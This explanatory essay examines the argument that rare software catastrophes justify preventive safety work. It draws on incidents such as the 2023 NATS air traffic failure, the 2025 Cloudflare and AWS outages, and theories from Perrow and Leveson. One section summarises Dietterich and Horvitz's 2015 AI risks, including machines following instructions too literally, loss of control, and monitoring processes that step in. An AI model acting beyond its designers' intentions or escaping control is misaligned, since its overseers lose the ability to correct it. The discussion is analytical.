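# Unpredictable failure in complex software, and whether rare catastrophes justify dedicated safety work

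## What is the argument from rare software failure?

The argument from rare software failure is a line of reasoning about how much effort society should put into preventing disasters that computer programs might cause. Large programs run aircraft, industrial plants, weapons and banks, and they contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. Most of those mistakes do little harm. The argument concerns the few that might do a great deal, and it concludes that preventing a catastrophe can be worth the money even when the catastrophe is unlikely. In steps, it runs:

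1. Complex software contains faults (defects in a program or its design, in everyday speech bugs) that its makers have not found.
2. Real-world data will trigger some of those faults.
3. Some software controls things whose failure would be catastrophic.
4. Preventive work can lower the probability of such a failure.
5. A small cut in the probability of a very large harm can be worth a certain cost.
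6. Therefore preventive work can be worth its cost even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

The premises about hidden faults and real-world data are empirical, and anyone with access to programs and their failure records can check them. Whether preventive work lowers the probability is also empirical, but harder to test, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the work. The third premise is mostly factual, since people can check whether a program controls a dam, but it includes a value judgement about how bad a flood must be to count as a catastrophe. The fifth is about choice, because data on software can't determine how much a government should pay for a slightly smaller chance of disaster.

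The facts that software has faults, that data triggers some of them, and that some software is critical also do not by themselves imply that a catastrophe can happen. The triggered faults might all be in harmless programs, or safeguards might catch every one that matters. The argument needs the further claim that a fault in some critical system could get past its safeguards. This claim is modest and hard to rule out for any complex system, but a critic with a particular system in mind should question it.

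### The terms

A gym's membership program illustrates most of the vocabulary. The program sets each renewal date by adding one to the year. That rule is a *fault*, because it gives a member who joins on 29 February 2028 a renewal date of 29 February 2029, which does not exist. A *failure* is an occasion when the system does not do what it should. In this case, the program crashes and the member cannot join. The *trigger* is the input or combination of conditions that turns a fault into a failure, here a new member signing up on a leap day.

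Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), call a fault dormant until some input activates it. They call the step between fault and failure an error, meaning a wrong internal state such as the impossible date in the gym computer's memory. Many errors never reach a user, because the program overwrites the bad value or a backup takes over. A program can also follow its specification exactly and still fail, if the specification misdescribed what people needed. In such cases people may recognise the failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was one.

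*Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995), a study of an operating system of several million lines over its first two years in customers' hands, noted that faults often stay dormant for several years after release. (The paper uses "trigger" for broad classes of condition, such as heavy load or an unusual hardware configuration, rather than for a single input as in the gym example.) Testing before release cannot find every fault, because there are too many possible inputs. A program that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion, and a tester checking a billion a second would need almost 600 years. The tester also can't safely skip inputs that are similar to one that worked, because a single bit out of thousands may separate an input that runs correctly from one that doesn't, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) pointed out in *Quantifying Software Validation*.

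An *operational profile* lists the inputs a system receives in real use and how often it receives each one. For the gym, that might be forty sign-ups a day in January, five a day in August, and a leap day every four years.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that nobody designed any single part to produce and that is hard to predict from the parts. For example, a traffic jam can form on a busy road with no accident or roadworks because each driver brakes gently to keep a safe distance, and the small slowings add up to a standstill. In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), Mogul applied the term to software and expected more unwanted emergent behaviour as systems grow larger and more interconnected. The computer scientist John Rushby asked in a set of slides, *Emergent Misbehavior*, whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected. He answered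 that they are probably just unexpected, though it may still be useful to treat them as a different kind of failure.

Avižienis and colleagues define a *catastrophic failure* as one whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit the system provides when it works. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a house fire would qualify. In arguments about rare catastrophes, "catastrophe" usually means very large, irreversible harm, from mass deaths to human extinction. A failure of a dam's gate controls that drowned the town below would be at the lower end of that range. The scale of harm matters because evidence that software could cause such a flood is not evidence that it could cause human extinction.

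*Expected value*, a term from the theory of choice, is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one in a thousand chance of a £500 prize has an expected value of 50p, so at £1 it is a poor buy on that measure.

### Why a deterministic program has a failure probability

The gym's program is deterministic, so given the same input and internal state, it does the same thing every time. It fails on every leap-day sign-up and on no other. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that a deterministic program's failures are still uncertain, because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances will make it fail or when those circumstances will come up. They are responding to a view they recall from discussions thirty years earlier,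 when some software experts concluded from determinism that it made no sense to talk about a program's reliability at all.

A little notation makes this exact. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives a formula for dangerous failures of a system that handles one request at a time and starts each request from the same state. The same form works for failures of any kind:

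$$p = \sum_{x} P_{op}(x)\,O(x)$$

Here $P_{op}(x)$ is the probability, given by the operational profile, that the next request is $x$, and $O(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The code determines $O$, so the only randomness comes from $P_{op}$. If the gym's sign-ups fall evenly over the 1,461 days of a four-year cycle, the failure probability $p$ is 1/1461, or about 0.07 per cent. If a second gym runs the same program but advertises a leap-day discount, so that a tenth of its sign-ups arrive on 29 February, its failure probability is 10 per cent.

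Counting faults is a bad way to measure reliability. Zhao illustrates this with a class of fault that the engineer Edward Adams found in nine large IBM products, where about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred of these lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, took the same data as evidence that debugging has diminishing returns, because the frequent faults are found and fixed early, which leaves the rare ones.

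This means that a program with thousands of unknown bugs isn't necessarily dangerous, because most of those bugs may hardly ever matter. But if 5,000 copies of the program run all year, a fault that appears once every 5,000 years in a single copy will appear about once a year somewhere. The sum above also counts every failure as 1, so a gym losing one customer counts as much as a town losing its dam.

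Bishop and colleagues think software engineers have neglected a second kind of uncertainty, which is doubt about the assessment itself. An engineer might put the failure probability below one in a thousand but be only 99 per cent confident of that. More evidence reduces this doubt but rarely removes it.

Not everyone accepts that probability is the right tool. Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering, wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that probability was the only candidate for a calculus of uncertainty. Jensen (2015), drawing on long experience with military systems, replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* that failures in combat are too irregular and interdependent for ordinary probability models, and that other formalisms handle them better. The objection is strongest when an opponent chooses the inputs, because there is then no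 settled profile of inputs to sample from. It is weak for the gym. Rare catastrophes fall in between, because we have the fewest records of the conditions that would cause one.

### An early version about AI

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz made a version of the argument to their fellow computer scientists in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015). Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Over the previous year, several prominent people, mostly from outside computer science, had warned that AI could threaten human survival.

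The article lists five classes of risk, starting with bugs. The others are cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally (the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem, as when a car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 mph), muddled handovers of control between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. On bugs, Dietterich and Horvitz start with ordinary software, where errors have already contributed to deaths and very large losses. Engineers carefully test and validate the software in autopilots and spacecraft, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted similar practices for AI. They thought this would be harder because engineers would also have to guarantee the behaviour of systems that learn from data and get good behaviour in situations nobody foresaw. As one remedy, they suggested a second process that monitors the first, checks it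 against the designers' intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm.

They were sceptical about loss of control, and thought that a runaway "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system designs ever more intelligent successors, ran counter to what computer scientists knew about the limits of computation. But they wrote that the field must keep investigating loss of control by any pathway, "even if we judge the risks to be very small" and far off. They added that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being especially intelligent.

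Dietterich and Horvitz argued for less than the full six-step argument does. They asked for research into whether the risk was significant, and for safety practices if it was. That is easier to defend than paying for prevention straight away, since a study is cheap and might find little to prevent. They gave no probability or calculation, and they ranked near-term problems, including bugs, as more important. They also separated the two halves of the argument, bugs and loss of control, although the phrase "any pathway" allows for a bug to cause loss of control.

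They were writing when general AI seemed distant, and they said that progress towards it had been surprisingly small. Eleven years later, general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution by AI agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. "Far in the future" therefore now looks wrong, but greater ability alone does not show whether "very small" is wrong too.

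### Likely, possible, preventable

People arguing about dedicated safety work often conflate three claims: that a catastrophic failure is likely, that one is possible and would be grave, and that safety work would help. Each claim needs different evidence, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

Whether a catastrophe is likely depends on the period and the number of machines considered. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from civil aviation, where a common requirement for a critical system is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The six-step argument does not require catastrophe to be likely over any particular period or number of machines, so a long record without disaster lowers the estimated probability but does not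 refute the argument.

How serious a failure is doesn't depend on how often it happens. Zhao separates reliability, which is about how often a system fails to provide its service, from safety, which is about intolerable harm. A chatbot that keeps getting recipes slightly wrong is unreliable but no great danger to anyone. A reactor's shutdown system may have to act only once in its life, but it is enormously important that it works that time. The argument is weak if it claims only that a catastrophic failure is possible, because nearly anything is possible. That is no reason to spend money until someone gives at least a rough estimate of the probability.

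Avižienis and colleagues group the ways of dealing with faults into four kinds. Engineers can prevent faults, find and remove them, build the system to keep working despite them, and estimate how many remain and what they might do. At the gym, that would mean using a well-tested calendar library, testing a leap day before launch, falling back to 1 March when a date does not exist, and checking old sign-up records to see how often the problem could arise. Estimating doesn't prevent failures by itself, but it shows where to put the effort. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system, so even a repair to a safety-critical program needs supporting evidence.

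Some people reject the first claim and still want the work done. *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by a writer with a low "P(doom)", slang for one's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The writer expects regulation to come anyway once AI starts taking jobs, and thinks it will be worse if nobody has done serious research on how to regulate. This reason is political and has little to do with multiplying a small chance by a large harm. Someone can also consistently think that a catastrophe is quite likely and still regard a given research programme as a waste of money, because it would not change the odds.

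## Why do bugs stay hidden until real-world data exposes them?

Metal machines fail partly because they wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, calls it "pure design", meaning that its failures always come from design faults, which come from people's mistakes. So when a program fails after five good years, the fault has usually been there since somebody last changed the code. The data reaching the program has changed, or something around it has, such as a neighbouring database.

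Testers miss such faults partly because they can try so few of the possible inputs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values. That makes 10²⁰ combinations, but most budgets pay for only a few hundred tests.

Testers also tend to try the cases they already have in mind. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial on ten commercial projects at six companies. In each project, two small teams tested the same application at the same time. One team chose tests from the requirements and from likely uses sketched on whiteboards. The other used a tool that covered every pair of input values, expected or not. The team with the tool found every defect the first team found, and it found more in five of the projects. The trial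 was small, and the co-author who ran it heads a company that sells such tools, but the result is consistent with people mostly testing what they can imagine.

A fault is especially easy to miss when it needs several conditions at once. Suppose an online shop's program charges the wrong amount only if the customer uses a gift voucher, sends the parcel abroad, pays in a foreign currency and changes the order after paying. If each of these is true of one order in a hundred, and they are independent, all four coincide in

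$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}$$

of orders. Ten thousand test orders, drawn at random from real ones, would have about a one in 10,000 chance of including such an order. A shop with a thousand orders a day would wait about 270 years for one, on average. A marketplace with ten million orders a day would get one every ten days.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the four conditions are independent. People who send parcels abroad are more likely to pay in a foreign currency, and if half of them do, the conditions coincide in one order in two million, 50 times as often as estimated. Conditions can also exclude each other, in which case multiplying their probabilities overestimates how often they coincide.

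### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

The company NATS controls aircraft flying over the UK. One of its programs, FPRSA-R, takes each incoming flight plan, picks out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace, and passes it on towards the controllers' screens. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, it received a plan it could not process. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator.

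The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and it was valid. It gave the route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. The rules did not require it to name the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, converted the plan to a European format and added more waypoints. The file that reached FPRSA-R therefore contained both the airline's original route and a longer list. The program then worked through these steps:

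1. It searched for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and found a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It identified the exit point as SITET and looked for SITET in the airline's original route. Eurocontrol had added that waypoint, so it wasn't there.
3. It tried the next waypoint along, ETRAT, which was also missing from the original.
4. It tried the one after that, DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original route did include a DVL, but this was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
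5. The program now had a flight that left UK airspace about six hours before entering it. It raised a critical exception, an error of last resort, and disconnected itself so that no corrupt data could reach a controller.
6. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The panel lists four conditions that must hold for such a failure:

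- The route includes two waypoints with the same code, both outside UK airspace, one before the aircraft enters and one after it leaves.
- One of the two is close to the exit point.
- The airline's plan includes the first of the two but not the second, which appears only in Eurocontrol's longer list.
- The airline's plan does not include the exit point.

None of these is unusual. Over 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, and the same flight had operated before, on tracks that varied slightly from day to day. But the combination had not occurred in about 15 million flight plans over five years.

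With both systems down, staff had to type in flight plans by hand, and capacity fell from about 800 plans an hour to about 60. Recovery took almost six hours. The message system upstream kept the problem plan at the front of its queue and sent it again every time engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, which then shut down again. NATS contacted the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after four hours, and Frequentis estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. The failure affected over 700,000 people, some of them for days, and the panel puts the total cost at roughly £75–100 million. NATS found no resulting safety incidents, because controllers cut the number of flights to what they could handle, so the failure was not a catastrophe.

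Testers could have found the bug by working through the documented rule for duplicate waypoint codes, without foreseeing the specific case of Devil's Lake and Deauville. Duplicate codes were a well-known problem in aviation, and NATS's own design document described how the program should handle them. Frequentis Comsoft missed that logic when it wrote the code, which had turned out more complex than expected. The CAA panel said it would have expected the manufacturer to test that function and NATS to check it on delivery. NATS argues that the combination was extremely hard to predict and that nobody can test every combination, which is fair for this particular flight plan.

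In June 2024, a NATS engineer ran the problem plan through the original 2018 version of the software, which handled it without failing. That version lacked the same piece of logic, but it had a separate check that detected nonsensical routes, so it set that one plan aside for manual handling and continued processing the rest. NATS had not known the check existed. The manufacturer had rewritten much of the software in 2021 to accommodate a change to the airspace managed from Prestwick, and the new version no longer included the check.

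NATS points out that no version had received the problem plan before, so the figure of 15 million plans remains a reasonable guide to how rare the trigger is. It is a much worse guide to how thoroughly the faulty version had been tested in use, because earlier versions, which would have survived the trigger, processed a good share of those plans. NATS also says that more than 400,000 test plans, including some with other patterns of duplicate waypoints, did not contain the combination. This is unsurprising, because if the trigger arises once in 15 million plans, 400,000 plans drawn from ordinary traffic have only about a 3 per cent chance of including it.

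### When the surroundings change

The unusual data in the NATS case came from outside the organisation, but internal data can cause the same damage, and people are less inclined to check it.

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025, much of that network began returning error pages, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file of "features", the traits of a request it uses to predict this. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilt the file, and Cloudflare's systems sent it to machines across the network.

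At 11:05 UTC engineers changed some database permissions so that users could see details of underlying tables they already had access to. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying a database. This had never mattered because only one database had been visible. After the change, the query also returned columns from a second database, which filled the file with duplicate rows.

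The software on Cloudflare's machines set aside memory for at most 200 features. About 60 were in use, so the limit must have looked generous. The new file exceeded it, and the newer version of the software crashed because it had no other way to handle an oversized file. The older version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules to block bots would have turned away many real people.

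This failure depended on two faults. If the query had named its database, the file would have stayed small. If the software had rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, visitors would probably have noticed very little. Both faults were harmless until a permissions change, made as part of an effort to make the database safer, exposed them.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, because the network kept failing and recovering, which internal errors rarely cause. They were updating the database in stages, and the query that ran every five minutes produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part and a good one otherwise. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, also happened to go down at the same time. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Cloudflare planned, among other fixes, to check the configuration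 files it generates as strictly as it checks user input.

The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight in 1996 is the classic example of old code failing on new data. Software reused from Ariane 4 failed when converting a number to a format too small to hold it. Kuhn and colleagues note that the only operational condition needed to trigger the failure was a horizontal velocity greater than Ariane 4's. The code had a good record on Ariane 4 because that rocket never reached such a velocity. In the formula for failure probability, $O(x)$ stayed the same, while $P_{op}(x)$ rose from about zero to about one.

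The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a business grows. According to the 2009 article by Kuhn and colleagues, developers of large, data-heavy programs often see components start to fail after months without trouble when usage jumps. The new customers' account records contain combinations of values that no earlier customer had.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

From 1999 onwards, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied how many conditions it takes to trigger a bug. Their findings are fairly encouraging for testing, which would be close to hopeless if triggers often involved dozens of conditions.

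Kuhn and colleagues began with 15 years of medical device recalls. Of the 342 recalls that involved software, 109 had enough detail to show what triggered the failure. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed the fault in all but three of those, or 97 per cent. The most complicated failure needed four conditions: the device had just given a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. A study of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server found that one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and colleagues then found a similar pattern in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data.

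A single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40 per cent of the web server's failures. Pairs of values caused another 30 per cent, and combinations of three brought the total to almost 90 per cent.

This matters because one test covers many small combinations at once. A single test of the 20-input device includes 190 different pairs of settings. With careful design, 180 tests cover every pair, and about 20,000 might cover every combination of four. Covering every combination of all 20 inputs would take 10²⁰. NIST describes testing all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", "within reason", in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024. It adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

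That caution is justified because most real inputs have far more than ten values, so testers must sort them into groups and assume that everything in a group behaves alike. The method also works less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. The studies also could only count faults that somebody had found and described. A fault that needs nine conditions would hardly ever cause a failure, so it would be unlikely to appear in a recall database, and its absence there is weak evidence that such faults don't exist.

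NATS splits the panel's four conditions for the air traffic failure into six attributes, which puts the failure at the top of NIST's range but still within it. Combination testing could therefore have caught it, but only if the testers had chosen the right attributes to combine. These attributes are relationships between parts of a route rather than settings, such as whether a code appears twice and whether one of those places lies beyond the UK. Somebody has to think of "contains a duplicate code" as something to vary before a tool can combine it with anything else. The design document could have suggested it in this case, but there may be no such hint for a problem that nobody has thought about.

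Kuhn and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that failures in released products took no more conditions to trigger than failures in the NASA system, which was still under development. One would expect development to remove the easy faults and leave customers with only the intricate ones. They warn against assuming that failures in the field always come from rare combinations of conditions. A comparison of so few systems can't settle much, but it suggests that some failures that look like freak coincidences result from inadequate testing.

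### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

A trigger with few conditions, such as a leap day, can still be very rare if those conditions seldom arise in use. The best-known evidence on how often they arise is still Adams's 1984 study of IBM software, which found a large class of faults that each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

Ladkin explains in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) that Adams worked from the design errors that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A few years of reports could reveal such rare faults because many customers ran the same programs.

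The study is old and covers mainframe software, so such faults may no longer make up a third of the total. People keep citing it because little has replaced it. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2020) points out that most collections of fault reports don't record how much people used the software. Without usage figures, a fault that appeared once in a week of use can't be distinguished from one that appeared once in a century of use. Adams had these figures because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

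Very rare faults can matter more as a group than individually. Suppose a program contains a thousand faults, each of which causes a failure once in 5,000 years. Together they cause a failure about once every five years, and almost every failure will come from a fault that has never caused one before on that machine. The people running the program could predict roughly how often it will fail, but not what the next failure will be.

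### How many faults are left?

Ordinary testing and everyday use reveal a fault only when something triggers it. Someone who reads the code can find the fault without waiting for that, but careful reading is slow, and large programs run to millions of lines. AI models that read and write code greatly reduce the work of searching, so they can look for faults that have gone unnoticed through decades of use.

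When an AI tool finds an old fault in a heavily used program, long use had clearly not removed every fault. The number remaining is still unknown, because a long list of finds could mean that the tool has found nearly all of the faults or only a small fraction.

Comparing two searches is more informative. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for faults. If two tools search a program independently and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ faults, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

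$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If each tool finds 100 faults and 50 are the same, the estimate is 200 in all, of which the tools have found 150. If only two are the same, the estimate is 5,000, and nearly all of them have not been found. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the tools don't share blind spots. AI models trained on much the same code probably do share them, and so tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimate too low.

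Even a good count of faults would not measure how much each one matters. Going by Adams's figures, many of the faults found by a thorough search would hardly ever have caused a failure by accident. But an attacker who learns what triggers a fault can trigger it deliberately, so one that ordinary customers would encounter once in 5,000 years could cause a failure the same day.

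## How can a system fail when its parts work as designed?

In both the NATS and the Cloudflare failures, engineers could point to a piece of code and call it wrong. Some failures have no such piece of code. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon asking millions of dollars for the same out-of-print textbook about flies, and he worked out why in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Each day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other seller's program then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that this seller didn't own a copy and meant to buy the cheaper one if an order came in. Each round multiplied the price by

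$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 days.

Both programs did what their owners wanted, and either would have worked well enough against an ordinary competitor. The fault was in how they interacted, which nobody had designed, so testing each program alone would not have revealed it.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents no matter how good their parts and staff are. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. This and other readings misled the operators into cutting back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.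 Perrow was interested in how problems that are minor by themselves, such as a stuck valve, combine in ways that the people in charge can't follow at the time.

He thought two properties made such accidents unavoidable when a system has both:

- *Interactive complexity* means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see.
- *Tight coupling* means that there is little slack, so one event leads quickly to the next and nobody has time to step in.

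A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a cancelled lecture can wait until next week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that nobody can organise its staff properly. Its complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, since no rulebook covers every combination of events, but its tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and so requires central control and drilled responses. Perrow also doubted that more safety devices would help much, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest.

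Perrow called the accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built. He accepted that they might be rare but still wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to be counterexamples. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on US aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), and La Porte and Paula Consolini added air traffic control in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). Both operations are hazardous and fast-moving but have very few serious accidents. The researchers found that these organisations change their structure as conditions change. On a quiet day, a carrier's crew follows rank and the rulebook. When aircraft are landing every minute, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor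 can stop a landing. If that is right, organisations can avoid Perrow's dilemma by switching between centralised and decentralised control.

A good safety record is weaker evidence against Perrow than it looks. Suppose he is right about some type of system, and each such system has an accident once in 200 years on average. Ten of them watched for 20 years would still have a 37 per cent chance of no accidents. Researchers also disagree about whether the counterexamples have the two properties. Nancy Leveson and colleagues pointed out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that air traffic control keeps aircraft far apart, which makes the system loosely coupled by design because controllers have time to correct mistakes.

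To test the theories against each other, researchers would have to rate systems for complexity and coupling before looking at their accidents. Otherwise a supporter of Perrow can call any safe system loosely coupled, and his critics can call any organisation that has an accident badly run. Perrow's theory predicts that, among equally well-run organisations, the more complex and tightly coupled ones will have more accidents, and that better management will at some point stop reducing them. The Berkeley view predicts that accident rates will depend mostly on how people organise the work and will keep falling as they organise it better.

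The few attempts at such a test tend to support Perrow, though not decisively. In 2001, Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries and found more accidental releases of hazardous material at the more complex ones, but complex refineries also have more equipment that can leak. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided with Perrow. He found many near misses, including some in which safety measures had added to the danger. A Berkeley researcher could reply that no weapon had exploded by accident. However, fatal accidents per flight in commercial aviation have fallen for decades while aircraft have become more complex, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Perrow's claim.

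The word "inevitable" also does less work than it seems to. If a system has any constant rate of accidents $\lambda$ per year, the chance of at least one accident in $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

which approaches certainty as $t$ grows, however small $\lambda$ is. An accident that is inevitable once in 50 years and one that is inevitable once in 50,000 years call for very different amounts of spending.

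### Accidents as failures of control

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. In her model, every system has limits it must stay within, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. She rejects the usual picture of an accident as a chain of events in which one part's failure causes the next.

One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. The spacecraft was supposed to switch off its engines when sensors in its legs detected the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could briefly produce the same signal. Investigators concluded that the software had most likely stored that signal and then cut the engines about 40 metres up. The legs unfolded properly, the sensors detected a jolt, and the software met its written requirements, which did not include ignoring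 early signals.

In Leveson's terms, the software was a controller, and like any controller it relied on a model of the thing it controlled. Its model recorded that the craft had landed. She lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

- The controller fails to give a command that is needed.
- It gives a command that causes a hazard.
- It gives the right command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
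- It stops a command too soon or continues it too long.

Before a system enters service, analysts can go through these for every command and ask what false belief or missing information could lead to each one. They can do the same for instructions from managers and regulators, who also act on what they think is happening. In the booksellers' case, the missing limit was a maximum price.

Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because engineers can add a missing limit. But her account is weak because it fits nearly any accident. Someone can always describe a control that would have prevented the accident, so a neat description is poor evidence for the theory. The theory should be judged by whether it helps engineers find hazards in advance that other methods miss.

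### How an overload can keep itself going

Large computer services are prone to a feedback loop in which a brief problem overloads the service, the overload causes behaviour that creates more load, and the service stays down after the original problem has gone. Nathan Bronson and colleagues named this a *metastable failure* in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021).

Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second, and customers' apps send it 60. Each app waits two seconds for an answer and then tries again, making up to three attempts in all. The server takes requests in order of arrival and cannot tell when an app has stopped waiting. One afternoon it freezes for ten seconds. By the end of the freeze, its queue holds:

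- 600 original requests
- 480 second attempts, from customers whose first attempt came in the first eight seconds
- 360 third attempts, from those whose first attempt came in the first six

The server starts again at full speed, but it needs more than 14 seconds to work through these 1,440 requests, so new requests wait much longer than two seconds. Every new request now fails and goes out three times. The server therefore receives 180 requests a second and handles 100, and the queue grows by 80 a second. No customer gets an answer in time, even though nothing is broken any more and the server is running at full capacity.

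If the apps never retried, the queue after the freeze would hold 600 requests, and the server, with spare capacity for 40 a second, would clear it in 15 seconds. Yet each app is right to retry, because requests occasionally get lost.

Engineers could end this failure by restarting the server with an empty queue. Retries already on their way would push the queue up to 160 requests, but the wait would be only 1.6 seconds, so the apps would get their answers and stop retrying. Without a limit on retries, the server can avoid this failure only if customers send fewer than about 33 requests a second, so that three times that traffic fits within its capacity. This would leave two-thirds of the capacity idle on a normal day. Limiting retries would require less idle capacity, but even one retry per request would be too many here, because traffic could reach 120 requests a second and the server can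 handle only 100.

In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Lexiang Huang and colleagues collected 22 cases of metastable failure from 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of these failures. The researchers also judged that at least four of 15 major Amazon Web Services outages over a decade were metastable failures. They relied largely on public incident reports, which companies tend to write about their worst outages, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is among small ones.

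### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, its data centres in northern Virginia had an outage that began when two automated processes updated the same record. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the sequence of events.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program, the Planner, regularly writes new plans for which addresses to list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They work independently, in separate locations, so that the loss of one does not stop the updates. Late on 19 October:

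1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran, but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans many generations old. It deleted the plan that had just come into force.

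This left the record empty, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from making further updates, and people had to repair it by hand.

Perrow would recognise the role of the backups, since this race could not have happened with a single Enactor. But a single Enactor would have been a single point of failure, so the outage does not show that AWS should have had fewer Enactors. A more obvious remedy would have been to check the plan's age again just before overwriting the record.

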